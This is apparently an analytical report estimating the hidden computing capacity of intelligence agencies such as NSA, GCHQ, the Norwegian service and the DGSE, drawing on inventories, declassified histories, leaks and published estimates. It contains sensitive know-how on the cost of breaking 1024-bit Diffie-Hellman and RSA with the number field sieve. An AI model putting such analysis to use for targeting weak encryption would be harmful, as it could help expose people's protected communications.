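The public would have learned very little even from full compliance with the FDCEA. The *FDCEA Compliance Report* (2025) has one row for the whole Defense Department. According to that row, the department has data centers, centralizes decisions about them, follows the government's physical-security process and has partly put in place a process for managing outages. The row includes no count, location or power figure. Some civilian agencies volunteered more. The Department of Veterans Affairs mentioned having at least 258 data centers, and the Department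 of Homeland Security gave the floor area of one site as 68,000 square feet.

Even this reporting is no longer required by law, because the revived statute expired on October 1, 2026. The following month, GAO's *Federal Data Centers* urged Congress to renew or replace it, noting that agencies' growing use of AI had increased the demands on their data centers. It found that 21 of the 24 agencies had data centers and that only five had new ones. Those figures are based on what the agencies reported, so they could be missing sites that agencies were free to leave out.

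### AI uses, electricity and public clouds

Federal agencies also publish inventories of how they use AI. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to publish one, although OMB addressed its April 2025 instructions on federal AI to the heads of all executive departments and agencies. The inventories are a poor guide to hardware in any case, since an entry for a translation tool, for example, does not show how many chips the tool runs on.

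The European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires data center owners or operators to report energy use and other measures of efficiency. It applies to sites with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, enough for about 400 H100s. It exempts data centers used for defence or civil protection, and those that provide services "exclusively with the final aim of" either.

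The exemption does not mention intelligence. A signals-intelligence agency under a defence ministry, such as Sweden's FRA, easily qualifies. Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, answers to the chancellor's office, so its position is less clear from the wording alone. But the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so governments are unlikely to conclude that an energy directive requires them to report their codebreaking computers.

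The word "exclusively" matters more for commercial sites, because the operator of a data center that serves a defence agency among many other customers has to report. The agency's computers are then included in the building's total but not listed separately.

The US Energy Information Administration collects data from utilities on how much electricity they sell to broad classes of customer. The totals include the electricity that NSA buys, but outsiders can't separate it from the electricity used by offices and shops.

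A survey of individual data centers would come closer, but analysts would still need to know which chips are inside to convert kilowatts into computing power. Pilz and colleagues found that the leading AI clusters became 1.34 times as energy-efficient each year between 2019 and 2025, so by the end of that period the same amount of power supported nearly six times as much computing. Two government sites with identical electricity use could therefore differ several-fold in capacity because one had older chips.

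In 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) set out a way of comparing countries by the public cloud regions where customers can rent AI chips. The method shows where chips are available but not how many there are. It also leaves out every classified cloud region, even when the company running it also runs public ones.

The table compares these inventories by who supplies the information, what they measure and whether a facility belonging to an intelligence agency would appear.

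| Inventory | Who reports | What is measured | Would an intelligence facility appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's GPU Clusters (retired) | Researchers, from public sources | Chips, peak speed, owner, power and cost | Only if someone had made it public |
| US federal data-center inventory (expired 2022) | 24 agencies, to OMB | Facilities, energy metering, outages and server use | NSA's, unless waived; the CIA's would not |
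| US Defense Department plan under the 2011 law | Military departments and defense agencies | Space, power and cooling at sites above 100 kilowatts | Not if the two chief information officers exempted it |
| US federal compliance reports (law expired October 2026) | 24 agencies | Whether management standards are met | No; the Defense Department has a single row |
| US inventories of AI uses | Civilian agencies | Applications of AI | No |
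| EU data-center reporting | Owners and operators of sites of at least 500 kilowatts | Energy use and efficiency | Not if used for defence; a shared commercial site would, without naming the agency |
| US electricity sales | Utilities | Power sold to each class of customer | Only within a total |
| OECD cloud measurements | OECD researchers, from cloud companies' offerings | Public cloud regions with AI chips | No |

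## Declassified, leaked and accidentally exposed documents

Government registers leave out codebreaking computers, but papers from inside the agencies sometimes become public. NSA has declassified histories of its older machines, and a server at New York University exposed the design of a newer one. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of secret documents in 2013. These papers are the best evidence that particular machines existed, but few help establish how much computing an agency owns now.

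### NSA's histories of its own computers

During the Second World War, American codebreakers used single-purpose machines. Their first general-purpose computer was ATLAS, which the Navy and a contractor finished in 1950. According to Sieg, it cost nearly $1 million and contained 2,700 vacuum tubes, and codebreakers used it on wartime Soviet espionage messages.

Two of the machines that followed fell well short of their plans, so an estimate based only on those plans would have overstated their capabilities. In the mid-1950s, listening sites around the world were sending NSA 37 tons of intercepts a month. The agency spent more than $3 million on a computer called NOMAD to sort them, but it couldn't handle the volume. HARVEST, which IBM built for NSA, entered service in 1962 with the first fully automated system for storing and retrieving tapes. It cost more than IBM had projected, ran more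 slowly than planned and could never run several programs at once, but NSA kept it until 1976.

By 1968 NSA had more than 100 computers, covering five acres. Sieg calls this the largest collection of advanced computers in the United States and probably in the world. These figures are the closest thing to a total in the declassified histories, but they don't include the computers' speed.

Sieg gives speeds for three later machines. A Cray X-MP, which NSA ran from 1983 to 1993, performed 420 million operations per second. The Cray Y-MP that replaced it reached 2.67 billion. FROSTBURG, a $25 million CM-5 from Thinking Machines, reached 65 billion.

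FROSTBURG's peak speed was 24 times that of the Cray Y-MP because of a change in design. Cray's machines were vector computers, in which a few very fast processors shared one large memory and each applied a single instruction to a whole row of numbers. FROSTBURG, a CM-5, was massively parallel. By 1993 it had 512 slower processors, each with its own memory, that exchanged data over a network.

In practice the gain was smaller. In the mid-1990s article from NSA's internal journal, the agency's specialists wrote that parallel machines far outperformed vector machines on some problems, but that most programmers fell far short of their peak speed. NSA had used its own parallel machines well only by assigning its best programmers to them. Its software for vector machines had also cost close to $3 billion to develop. Researchers working out how an unfamiliar cipher operated still preferred vector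 machines, which gave them quick answers and let them experiment.

The article is undated, but it describes Hewlett-Packard's agreement to buy the computer maker Convex as new, which places it around late 1995. NSA released it in September 2012. Most of its numbers are about suppliers. Sixteen American supercomputer makers had failed or left the business within a few years, and Cray's revenue was flat at about $950 million a year. That revenue is a very loose upper limit on what NSA can have spent on Crays in a year. The released text doesn't give the number of machines the agency had or their combined speed.

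A count based on suppliers' sales would also miss some of the hardware. NSA opened a chip factory in 1991, partly because some of its chips were too highly classified to buy on the open market, according to the agency's page about its museum. The factory made chips for NSA's supercomputers and for other defense and intelligence systems.

### How reliable are the histories?

The histories contain mistakes. Sieg writes that NSA bought Cray's first machine in 1976, but also that the X-MP of 1983 was the first supercomputer Cray delivered to a customer. The museum page has the same claim about the X-MP. That machine was most likely the first X-MP Cray delivered, and one writer probably copied the other's mistake. Sieg also gives the capacity of a tape library as 30 terabytes, although its 6,000 cartridges held 50 gigabytes each, for a total of 300 terabytes.

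Claims about size need the same care. The museum page describes NSA's computers as "among the largest in the country" near the top, but further down it describes the agency's supercomputing facility as the largest in the world.

Gunter Ahrendt's 1994 ranking of computing sites allows a rough check on the journal article's similar claim that NSA had the world's largest "single-site, single-mission" supercomputer complex. Even with the big Cray T3D that he missed, NSA headquarters would have scored only about 77 percent as high as the leader, Japan's National Aerospace Laboratory. The claim could still be true, because NSA may have counted special-purpose machines, which Ahrendt did not, and it had more than a year to buy new computers between the ranking and the article. "Single-mission" also excludes every center that serves a mixture of users.

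The histories do, however, support Ahrendt on individual machines. FROSTBURG's speed matches that of a 512-processor CM-5, which he and the TOP500 both listed for NSA. The Y-MP's speed and its 32 gigabytes of memory, an enormous amount in 1993, suggest that it was an M98, the eight-processor, large-memory version, which Ahrendt also listed. An outsider had therefore probably identified both machines while NSA was still using them, which makes the rest of his inventory more credible.

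### WindsorGreen

In December 2016, a security researcher searching for devices left open to the internet found a backup drive at New York University's Institute for Mathematics and Advanced Supercomputing that anyone could read without a password. The Intercept, which reported the discovery in 2017, calls the researcher Adam to protect his job. The drive held dozens of documents, totaling hundreds of pages, about WindsorGreen, a computer IBM was developing with the university and the Defense Department. The university took the files down after Adam reported them.

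The files, which belonged to IBM, date from 2005 to 2012. None seems to have had a government classification, although some had notices limiting them to US government agencies. IBM allowed only American citizens to work on the project, and certain jobs required a top-secret clearance. The documents do not name NSA as the customer, but the machine's purpose suggests that it was, as does the appearance of the machine's predecessor, WindsorBlue, in NSA papers that Snowden leaked.

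Both machines use an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), a chip designed for a narrow range of tasks. IBM planned to move the chip from a 90-nanometer manufacturing process to a 32-nanometer one, which makes smaller transistors. It expected the new chip to be at least twice as fast as WindsorBlue's in half the area, and hoped it would use half the power. IBM expected development to cost a small fraction of what WindsorBlue's had, because most of the surrounding system could stay the same.

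If IBM met those targets, an agency could have run twice as many chips on the same power supply, each twice as fast, for about four times the total speed. It could then have searched for encryption keys that were two bits longer in the same time. The goal was cautious, because shrinking transistors from 90 to 32 nanometers ideally fits nearly eight times as many, (90/32)², into the same area.

The Intercept showed the files to three experts. Çetin Kaya Koç, who runs a cryptography laboratory at the University of California, Santa Barbara, had seen nothing like the machine in industry or universities. Codebreaking and some work in computational biology were the only uses he could think of that would justify the expense. Another expert, who asked to remain anonymous, thought its most likely use was guessing the passwords on protected data, and possibly breaking older 1024-bit RSA keys, which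 belong to a widely used public-key system.

Andrew Huang, a hardware researcher, made the boldest comparison, judging WindsorGreen "many orders of magnitude" ahead of the fastest codebreaking machines he had known of. But he estimated that it weakened certain kinds of encryption by about a hundredfold, or two orders of magnitude, and called this a wild guess. The two statements may refer to different tasks, but they differ enough that neither is a good basis for a numerical estimate.

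Huang also thought that a hundredfold gain would do little against a careful target. One of his examples was hash functions, which reduce a file of any length to a short fingerprint. A forger wants two different files with the same fingerprint, so that a signature on the harmless one also fits the harmful one. Without shortcuts, finding them takes about 2^(*n*/2) steps for an *n*-bit fingerprint, which is 2^80 for the older function SHA-1 and 2^128 for its replacement, SHA-256. Switching to SHA-256 therefore makes the search 2^48 (about 280 trillion) times longer, far more than a machine that is 100 times faster can offset. Shortcuts against SHA-1 make the real gap even wider. For RSA, Huang advised moving from 1024-bit to 4096-bit keys.

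The reply works less well for passwords, because most people don't choose random ones and nobody can lengthen the password on a file that an agency has already copied. Adding one random character to a password would cancel almost all of the hundredfold gain, since a standard keyboard has 95 printable characters. British intelligence had password cracking in mind when it considered buying WindsorBlue. In a 2012 document quoted by The Intercept, Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), Britain's signals-intelligence agency, complained that its password-recovery service was receiving rapidly growing volumes of encrypted material and that its targets were choosing better passwords.

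Schneier (2017), in *NSA Brute-Force Keysearch Machine*, was frustrated that The Intercept had not published most of the files. He could not tell what key lengths the machine could search, whether it was better suited to ordinary ciphers or public-key systems, or whether it tried random keys or likely passwords. Some of the documents later appeared online. He thought it reasonable to assume that NSA did large general calculations in advance and stored the results to speed up attacks on particular messages. If so, even an exact figure for the machine's speed would understate how quickly it could break a given message.

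The files don't show whether IBM ever delivered WindsorGreen. The latest are from 2012, some are drafts that IBM intended to review in 2013, and the schedule put completion in 2014 at the earliest. NSA declined to comment, and neither IBM nor the Defense Department answered The Intercept. IBM probably finished the project, because it reused most of a working system and was less risky than NOMAD. Even so, estimating capacity from the design of one machine would also require knowing how many machines each agency bought.

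### Norway and Britain

According to an information paper dated April 17, 2013, the Norwegian Intelligence Service was "in the process of acquiring" STEELWINTER, a supercomputer derived from WindsorBlue (NSA, 2013). The NSA and the Norwegian service had agreed to develop software for it together. Snowden leaked the paper, and the Norwegian newspaper Dagbladet reported on it in April 2014.

The $100 million reported with the purchase was for more than the computer, STEELWINTER, whose share is unknown. *Norwegian Intelligence Service acquires supercomputer* (2014), by the European digital-rights group EDRi, describes the machine as part of a $100 million investment program. NSA's paper describes the money as an increase in the Norwegian service's budget, intended to modernize everything from collecting signals to processing them. The paper predates delivery, so it is evidence that the purchase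 was under way, not that the computer was working.

When Dagbladet reported the acquisition, Kjell Grandhagen, who headed the service, said that his agency handled large amounts of data and needed "relatively high computing power". Intelligence chiefs rarely discuss such purchases on the record, but his remark included no figures.

Unnamed intelligence sources told Dagbladet, in a passage that Statewatch (2014) quotes, that the Norwegians wanted the machine to find useful items in large volumes of data. But the Norwegian service's partner in the software project was NSA's cryptanalysis service, which suggests the purpose was codebreaking. The machine could have served both purposes, since much of the most interesting data was encrypted. Håvard Raddum, a Norwegian cryptologist, told Dagbladet that even the most powerful computers could not break strong encryption, but that a supercomputer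 would help if the encryption was weak or the codebreakers already knew part of the key.

The same sources said that Norway had been sending large amounts of data to the NSA for analysis and wanted to do more of the work at home. If computing power were counted by the country that owns it, Norway's total would have left out the American computing it relied on. That total would rise once the work moved to Oslo, even if the two countries together processed no more than before.

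The leaked British papers include hardware counts, which are rarer. On one slide, GCHQ described a massively parallel computer called Cyclops, apparently a forerunner of the Windsor machines. The agency had 800 processor cores at the time and planned to have 2,000 in July 2010, 45,000 that December and 180,000 in April 2011. That would be 90-fold growth in the nine months from July, but the slide doesn't show whether GCHQ kept to the plan.

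Cyclops also combined features of special-purpose and general-purpose machines. GCHQ credited it with the power of a special-purpose device but noted that staff could program it in C, an ordinary programming language, and that it suited many tasks. The Intercept, by contrast, thought WindsorGreen would perform miserably at anything outside its specialty. The main limit on Cyclops was its memory of a few megabytes per core, which is enough for testing keys or guessing passwords, where each core can work alone, but too little for problems that need random access to a very large dataset.

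Another set of slides (GCHQ, 2012) describes the computers GCHQ used to sort its intercepts. The agency was recording about 50 billion events a day, such as website visits and sightings of a target's device. It analyzed them on three clusters, each with about 900 servers of eight cores and 64 gigabytes of memory. Together, the clusters had about 21,600 cores and 170 terabytes of memory.

Because these were ordinary servers, their speed is fairly easy to estimate. The cluster at an unnamed Swedish agency that entered the TOP500 in 2007 reached about 7.5 gigaflop/s per core. At that rate, the three British clusters together would have reached about 0.16 petaflop/s, 1 percent of the speed of Sequoia, the Livermore machine that led the list in June 2012. Newer processors would have done somewhat better. This method does not work for Cyclops, because a core built for codebreaking may do very little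 floating-point arithmetic, so the 1.35 petaflop/s it gives for 180,000 Cyclops cores is meaningless. GCHQ seems to have rated Cyclops at 30 times the power of a computer called Daytona Beach, but the slide does not give Daytona Beach's speed.

### What French officials have said

Bernard Barbier, technical director of France's foreign intelligence service, the DGSE, described a codebreaking computer in public before the Snowden leaks. The DGSE also leads French signals intelligence. *Cryptologie et SSI de demain* (2010), the program of a conference held by ARCSI, an association of cryptology specialists, lists a talk by Barbier on September 30, 2010, about the challenge the internet posed to cryptography and technical intelligence. The conference was free to anyone who registered.

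The program does not mention a machine. The account of Barbier's remarks comes from *Revelation of Extensive Electronic Spying by French Intelligence*, a 2013 article by the Le Monde reporters Follorou and Johannès, available in English translation. They report that he spoke in 2010 of developing a computer based on field-programmable gate arrays, rewirable chips like the $200 one that Blaze and colleagues described for testing keys. Barbier called the result "probably the biggest data processing center in Europe after the English", able to handle tens of petabytes.

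Barbier may have been describing a codebreaking machine and a data center next to it as if they were one system, since rewirable chips are good for testing keys and petabytes measure stored data. His comparison with Britain is also only as reliable as his knowledge of GCHQ's computers.

Follorou and Johannès add that France was said to be among the top five in computing capacity, after the United States, Britain, Israel and China. The ranking presumably refers to intelligence agencies, since Israel did not rank that high among owners of public supercomputers. Russia's absence is surprising. Follorou and Johannès give neither a source nor a unit of measurement, so the ranking is of little use.

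Bernard Émié, then head of the DGSE, told a closed parliamentary hearing in April 2023 that France's cryptology installations had received major investment and that the DGSE ran them for the whole intelligence community. The published record, Assemblée nationale's *Audition, à huis clos, de M. Bernard Emié* (2023), shows that he also said signals intelligence took a good third of the agency's budgets and put the DGSE's funding for 2019 to 2025 at €3 billion, excluding a new headquarters.

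If both statements refer to the same money, signals intelligence received a little over €1 billion in seven years, or about €150 million a year. That had to cover interception equipment and data storage as well as codebreaking. Frontier cost $600 million, so on these figures the DGSE could not have bought a comparable machine without giving up most of its other technical spending for several years. This limit is approximate because other parts of the French state may have paid for some of the shared installations.

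### How old the numbers are

The table gives the delay between a machine's first use, or a document's writing, and the date by which it was public. The last column applies Blaze and colleagues' rule of thumb, a doubling every 18 months.

| Machine or document | First used or written | Public by | Delay in years | Growth in computing power per dollar over the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARVEST | 1962 | 2009 | 47 | About 3 billion times |
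| Cray X-MP | 1983 | 2009 | 26 | 165,000 times |
| NSA's article on supercomputers | About 1995 | 2012 | 17 | 2,600 times |
| Cray Y-MP | 1993 | 2000 | 7 | 25 times |
| Last WindsorGreen files | 2012 | 2017 | 5 | 10 times |
| NSA's paper on Norway | 2013 | 2014 | 1 | 1.6 times |

The delays for HARVEST and the X-MP are upper limits, because they run to January 2009, the date of an archived copy of the museum page, and NSA or someone else may have disclosed the machines earlier. For the Y-MP, the table uses the year the museum put it on display, although Ahrendt had probably listed it by 1994.

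Leaks and accidents revealed information much sooner than declassification did, but even the newest of these papers is now more than 13 years old. An analyst could try to update an old figure by assuming that the agency kept spending the same amount, but most of the papers give no speed to start from, and the leaked American intelligence budget for 2013 lists dollars instead of machines. GCHQ's three sorting clusters are an exception, with a combined speed of 0.16 petaflop/s. If computing power per dollar doubled every 18 months from May 2012 to December 2026, that speed would have grown to about 137 petaflop/s, or to 25 if it doubled every two years. Either figure would still leave out every machine that GCHQ uses to break codes.

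## What it costs to break codes, and why the hardware suits AI poorly

When no document gives a machine's speed, an analyst can work backwards, from an attack that an agency seems to have made to the machine it would have needed. If the attack takes *W* core-years of computing (a core-year is what one processor core does in a year) and the agency finished it in *t* years, the number of cores was

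*N* = *W* / *t*

An attack of 6 million core-years takes 6 million cores for one year, or 600,000 cores for ten. The analyst also has to know *W* for the method the agency used and show that the agency made the attack, which is harder than the division.

The best-documented case comes from *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, a 2015 paper that offers an explanation of how the NSA was reading the traffic of virtual private networks (VPNs), the encrypted tunnels that companies and governments use to connect their offices over the internet. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) revised the paper's cost estimates sharply downward.

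### One calculation, many connections

Most VPNs set up their keys with Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two computers agree on a secret over a line that others can monitor. The computers openly choose a large prime number *p* and another number *g*. One picks a secret number *a* and sends the remainder when *g*^*a* is divided by *p*. The other picks *b* and sends the remainder for *g*^*b*. Each then raises the remainder it received to the power of its own secret number and divides by *p* again. Both get the remainder for *g*^(*ab*), which is the shared key. An eavesdropper knows *p*, *g* and the two remainders that were sent, but has to recover *a* or *b*, a problem called the discrete logarithm.

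The fastest known method for large primes is the number field sieve, which has four stages. Polynomial selection sets up the problem. Sieving searches an enormous range of numbers for those with only small prime factors, each of which gives an equation. Linear algebra solves the equations together and produces a table of logarithms. Descent uses the table to find the secret number behind one connection. The first three stages depend only on *p*, so an attacker can do them once for each prime and keep the table.

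This matters because many servers share the same primes. Suitable primes are slow to generate, so many programmers used standard ones. When Adrian and colleagues scanned a sample of the internet in 2015, about two-thirds of the VPN servers whose preferences they could determine chose the same 1024-bit prime, Oakley Group 2, which dates from 1998. A table for that prime would also have exposed connections to 26 percent of SSH servers, which administrators use to control computers remotely. A table for a different prime would have exposed connections to 18 percent of the encrypted (HTTPS) sites among the million most popular websites.

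The researchers tested the method on 512-bit primes, a size left over from American export rules of the 1990s. The precomputation took a week for each prime, and after that, breaking a single connection took about 70 seconds. Aaronson notes in *NSA in P/poly* that the week's work produced only 2.5 gigabytes of data. An agency could copy a table like that for an ally, which could then decrypt connections without owning the supercomputer that produced it.

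### The price of a 1024-bit prime

Nobody had publicly done the calculation for a 1024-bit prime, so Adrian and colleagues scaled up from 768 bits. They used the sieve's theoretical running time, which is roughly proportional to

exp(1.923 × (ln *p*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *p*)^(2/3))

The computation needed to break Diffie-Hellman key exchange grows 1,220-fold when the prime it uses goes from 768 to 1024 bits. In 2015, "Imperfect Forward Secrecy" estimated that a 768-bit prime would take 36,500 core-years, which implied about 45 million for 1024 bits. The following year, another team completed a 768-bit calculation in about 4,900 core-years, and the estimate for 1024 bits fell to 6 million.

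| | 2015 estimate | 2019 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sieving | 10 million core-years | 5 million core-years |
| Linear algebra | 35 million core-years | 1.1 million core-years |
| Descent, per connection | 30 core-days | 30 core-days |
| Custom hardware to process one prime a year | Hundreds of millions of dollars | $13 million |

Adrian and colleagues warn that estimates of this kind are often wrong by a factor of ten. The formula has gained firmer support since then because Google Research published proofs of the sieve's running time that don't rely on unproven assumptions, according to BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026). But the formula describes how the work grows as numbers become very large, and it could still be off by a sizable amount at 1024 bits.

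The dollar figures depend on further assumptions. For sieving, Adrian and colleagues updated a 2007 chip design and estimated that the work would take 3 million custom chips. At $2 each, plus $2 million for design, these would cost $8 million. They based their linear algebra estimate on Titan, a $94 million American supercomputer with 300,000 processor cores. Titan would have needed 117 years for the 2015 workload, so finishing in one year would have taken about $11 billion worth of Titans. They assumed custom chips would cut this cost 80-fold, to about $140 million. With the 2019 workload, the same steps give less than $400 million for Titans and $5 million for custom chips.

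The factor of 80 is the least reliable part of the calculation. It comes from an estimate for factoring, where the matrix contains only zeros and ones, but the matrix for discrete logarithms has larger entries. Adrian and colleagues called the assumption optimistic. Without it, their 2019 total is closer to $400 million than to $13 million. The NSA could have afforded either, since the budget program that includes the agency received $10.5 billion in 2012.

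### How well the leaked documents fit

NSA documents published by Der Spiegel describe a system that decrypts VPN traffic just by listening. It sends a connection's opening messages (the handshake) to high-performance computers at NSA headquarters and at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which return a key while the encrypted traffic waits in a buffer for up to 15 minutes. If each descent takes 30 core-days, about 2,900 cores could break one connection in 15 minutes.

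The system's requirements also match those of an attack on Diffie-Hellman, which needs both sides of the handshake and, in the older version of the protocol, any password that the two ends had shared in advance. The documents list these as prerequisites. Adrian and colleagues put most weight on the system's apparent ability to work on a wide range of VPNs, whether or not NSA had broken into the devices.

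The documents also set a target of 100,000 keys an hour. If every key needed its own descent, that would take 72 million ordinary cores, or 240 Titans. About 22 million of the custom sieving chips could do the same work, for roughly $43 million before boards, memory and power. The real requirement was probably much lower, because one handshake can yield several keys and a more thorough precomputation reduces the computation each descent needs. Still, decrypting connections day to day could have needed a bigger machine than the precomputation.

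Adrian and colleagues could not rule out other explanations. NSA also planted malware on routers, but according to the documents this worked without the handshake, so it looks like a separate method. The agency collected VPN passwords from router configurations and administrators' messages. A password alone doesn't give a passive listener the key, but it would help an attacker who could interfere with the connection. Some VPN products may have had flaws, such as predictable random numbers, that made the secret numbers easy to guess.

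The prime could also be weak. *How the NSA broke trillions of encrypted connections* (Cannoy, 2016) relays the finding that someone can construct a 1024-bit prime with a hidden trapdoor and then exploit it "with modern academic computing resources". Oakley Group 2 probably has no such trapdoor, because its designers derived its prime from the digits of pi. If a prime's origin is unknown, a successful attack on it would not be evidence that the attacker has a large computer.

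The mathematical attack remains a good explanation for the VPN system. But even if NSA carried out the attack, the precomputation was a one-time job, so the agency could have scrapped the machine afterwards and kept the table.

### Longer keys and new records

Much of the internet has moved away from 1024-bit primes. After the 2015 paper, the main browsers began rejecting the shortest primes, and Chrome dropped this form of Diffie-Hellman altogether. Adrian and colleagues recommended primes of at least 2048 bits or, preferably, an elliptic-curve version of the exchange, where precomputation helps much less. A table for Oakley Group 2 would therefore let an agency decrypt a smaller share of new traffic, though it would still work on old traffic the agency had recorded.

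Attacks on RSA are the best public test of how much computing the sieve needs on current hardware. An RSA key contains the product of two secret primes, and a variant of the sieve can find them. A team factored RSA-250, a 250-digit challenge number, in 2020. In September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260, which Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the 2020 team, expected to take about three times as much computing. Hall's *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* reported that Lu had seemingly not used AI, but kjfriedo's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* credits GPUs and AI agents.

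Sixteen days later, an Anthropic researcher broke the record again (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) published the two factors of an 896-bit number, which he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on GPUs. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which works out to an average of 1,100 GPUs. According to technews (2026), in *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話*, the job used up to 2,048 GPUs when they weren't needed for more important work, and the underlying algorithm was no faster than before.

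By the formula above, breaking a 1024-bit RSA key takes about 30 times as much work as breaking an 896-bit one, or 900 GPU-years. The same 2,048 GPUs could do it in a little over five months. On the 2019 figures, a 1024-bit Diffie-Hellman prime takes about five times as much work as a 1024-bit RSA key, so it would occupy roughly 5,000 GPUs for a year. xAI's Colossus reportedly had 20 times that many in 2024. Proof that NSA had done the precomputation would therefore be poor evidence that it had a very large machine by current standards.

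*Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that a 2048-bit key is about 35 billion times as hard to factor as RSA-896. That comes to a trillion GPU-years. An agency that could read 2048-bit traffic would therefore almost certainly be using a better method or a stolen key, and its success would not be evidence of how large its computers are.

### Better algorithms, smaller machines

If a new method cuts the work of breaking a code by some factor, the size of the computer inferred from a successful break falls by the same factor. Between the 2015 and 2019 versions of *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, better software and a better way of choosing polynomials cut the estimated work more than sevenfold. Outsiders therefore inferred a much smaller machine, although whatever NSA had built by 2015 had not changed.

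In November 2026, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found ways to reduce the computing needed to forge signatures and factor keys in older 1024-bit RSA, though 2048-bit keys remain secure (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки*, reports a 3.5-fold cut in computing. A cut of that size would reduce the 900 GPU-years above to about 260. In September, Ferreira (2026), in *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*, described an attack that needs less computing to break RSA without the random padding that most products add, though it was not yet practical.

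An agency's mathematicians may also know unpublished methods, so the public estimate is not a reliable minimum for what the agency owns. It isn't a maximum either, because the agency may have much more computing power than one attack needs. The findings that AI companies disclosed to the US government in December 2026 add to the uncertainty. *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?* (Stone, 2026) reports that NSA and two other government bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but did not name the affected algorithms. Outsiders therefore can't tell which estimates to lower.

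### Codebreaking chips and AI chips

Neural networks mostly multiply large, dense matrices, in which few entries are zero. They tolerate rounding, so AI chips work with numbers of 16 bits, 8 bits or fewer. Training a large model also requires fast links between chips, because thousands of them split the work and must constantly exchange results.

Testing a key for an ordinary cipher has almost nothing in common with AI computation. The chip shifts, swaps and compares bits, needs very little memory, and communicates only to receive a range of keys and report a match. Sieving, a step in factoring large numbers, needs more memory, but it also splits easily and uses exact integers.

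Like AI, the linear algebra in the number field sieve involves a huge matrix, but almost all of its entries are zero. In the 512-bit experiment, only about 113 of the 2.2 million entries in each row were not zero, so an AI chip's matrix circuits would spend nearly all their time multiplying by zero. The arithmetic also has to be exact, on numbers as long as the prime, since one wrong bit can spoil the result. This stage needs memory and fast communication most. For a 1024-bit prime, the 2019 estimate is a matrix of 0.8 billion rows. If each row has as many nonzero entries as in the experiment, the matrix and one column of 1024-bit numbers take up nearly half a terabyte, about six times the memory of an H100.

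GPUs can substitute for key-testing chips, but not the other way around. GPUs have general integer circuits alongside their matrix circuits, which is why an AI company's idle chips could factor RSA-896. A key-testing chip has no circuits for multiplying matrices, and new software can't add them. The Intercept reported Andrew Huang's guess that WindsorGreen would beat any TOP500 supercomputer of its time at cryptography. It would probably have been useless for a large language model.

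Price gives an agency a reason to keep buying both GPUs and custom hardware. The 5,000 GPUs needed for a Diffie-Hellman prime would cost $175 million at about $35,000 each, the estimated price per chip for Colossus, while custom hardware would cost $13 million. If the 80-fold saving on linear algebra is wrong, the GPUs may be cheaper. A budget for codebreaking computers therefore can't be converted into a number of AI chips using their market price.

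Ordinary servers fall in between. Training takes about six operations for every parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and every token (a word or part of one) of training text. A model with 70 billion parameters, modest by 2026 standards, and 1.4 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^23 operations. A thousand H100s running at 40 percent of their 16-bit peak could do this in 17 days. GCHQ's three sorting clusters of 2012, at twice their estimated 64-bit speed, would need 58 years. The clusters would have matched about four H100s on Linpack but less than one in training. They had enough memory, 170 terabytes, to run the finished model slowly.

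| Machine | Codebreaking | Run a large model? | Train a large model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom key-testing or sieving chips | Very good at one task | No | No |
| Programmable codebreaking machines with little memory, such as Cyclops | Good for key tests and password guessing | Not usefully | No |
| Clusters of ordinary servers | Any attack, but slowly | Yes, slowly | Not in a useful time |
| Supercomputers with GPUs, such as Frontier | Good for most attacks | Yes | Yes |
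| AI clusters, owned or rented | Good for most attacks, often at a higher price than custom chips | Yes | Yes |

A baseline of AI computing power can therefore leave out the machines in the first two rows, however large they are. A hidden GPU cluster counts in full, even if the agency bought it only to break codes, because it could train a model with different software.

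## Buildings, electricity and budgets

A large computer needs a building, power and cooling, whatever chips it uses. An agency can keep the machine secret, but someone has to ask Congress to fund the building, hire contractors and arrange the electricity and water. The government has published how many megawatts are available to the computers at two NSA sites, so outsiders can work out the most hardware each site could run.

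### NSA's known computing sites

NSA is part of the Defense Department, so its big construction projects appear in the department's public budget. In the budget forms, NSA treats the number of staff as classified and describes its mission only as "Agency activities are classified", but it lists the electrical load, the strength of the floors and the cost of perimeter security. The CIA is outside the department, so its buildings don't appear there.

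The Utah Data Center, at Camp Williams, a National Guard base, is the larger of the two sites. The Department of Defense's *Military Construction Defense Wide* (2012) lists its "technical load", the power for computing equipment excluding cooling, as 65 megawatts. The official cost was $1,529.5 million, and completion was due in December 2013.

Press figures for the price of the Utah Data Center range from $1.2 billion to $2 billion, partly because they count different things. The $1.2 billion figure is the main construction contract, according to ENR's *Construction of National Cyber Security Center Gets Under Way in Utah*. Deseret News' *Big Brother is coming* (2009) reported $1.9 billion, and a 2012 Wired graphic, *Utah Data Center*, reported $2 billion. Adding $192 million of equipment and utilities from other budgets to the official total gives about $1.72 billion, so the two higher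 figures are either wrong or include some of the computers.

It is less clear when the NSA's Utah data center began operating. In 2009, Data Center Dynamics reported a plan for a first phase of 30 megawatts by March 2013. Officials held a ribbon-cutting in May 2013, but an NSA spokesperson said in TheBlaze's *NSA confirms and explains ribbon cutting for giant Utah data center* (2013) that it marked the completion of only one part of the project. Neither the ceremony nor the budget's completion date shows when the computers were running or how much of the 65 megawatts they used.

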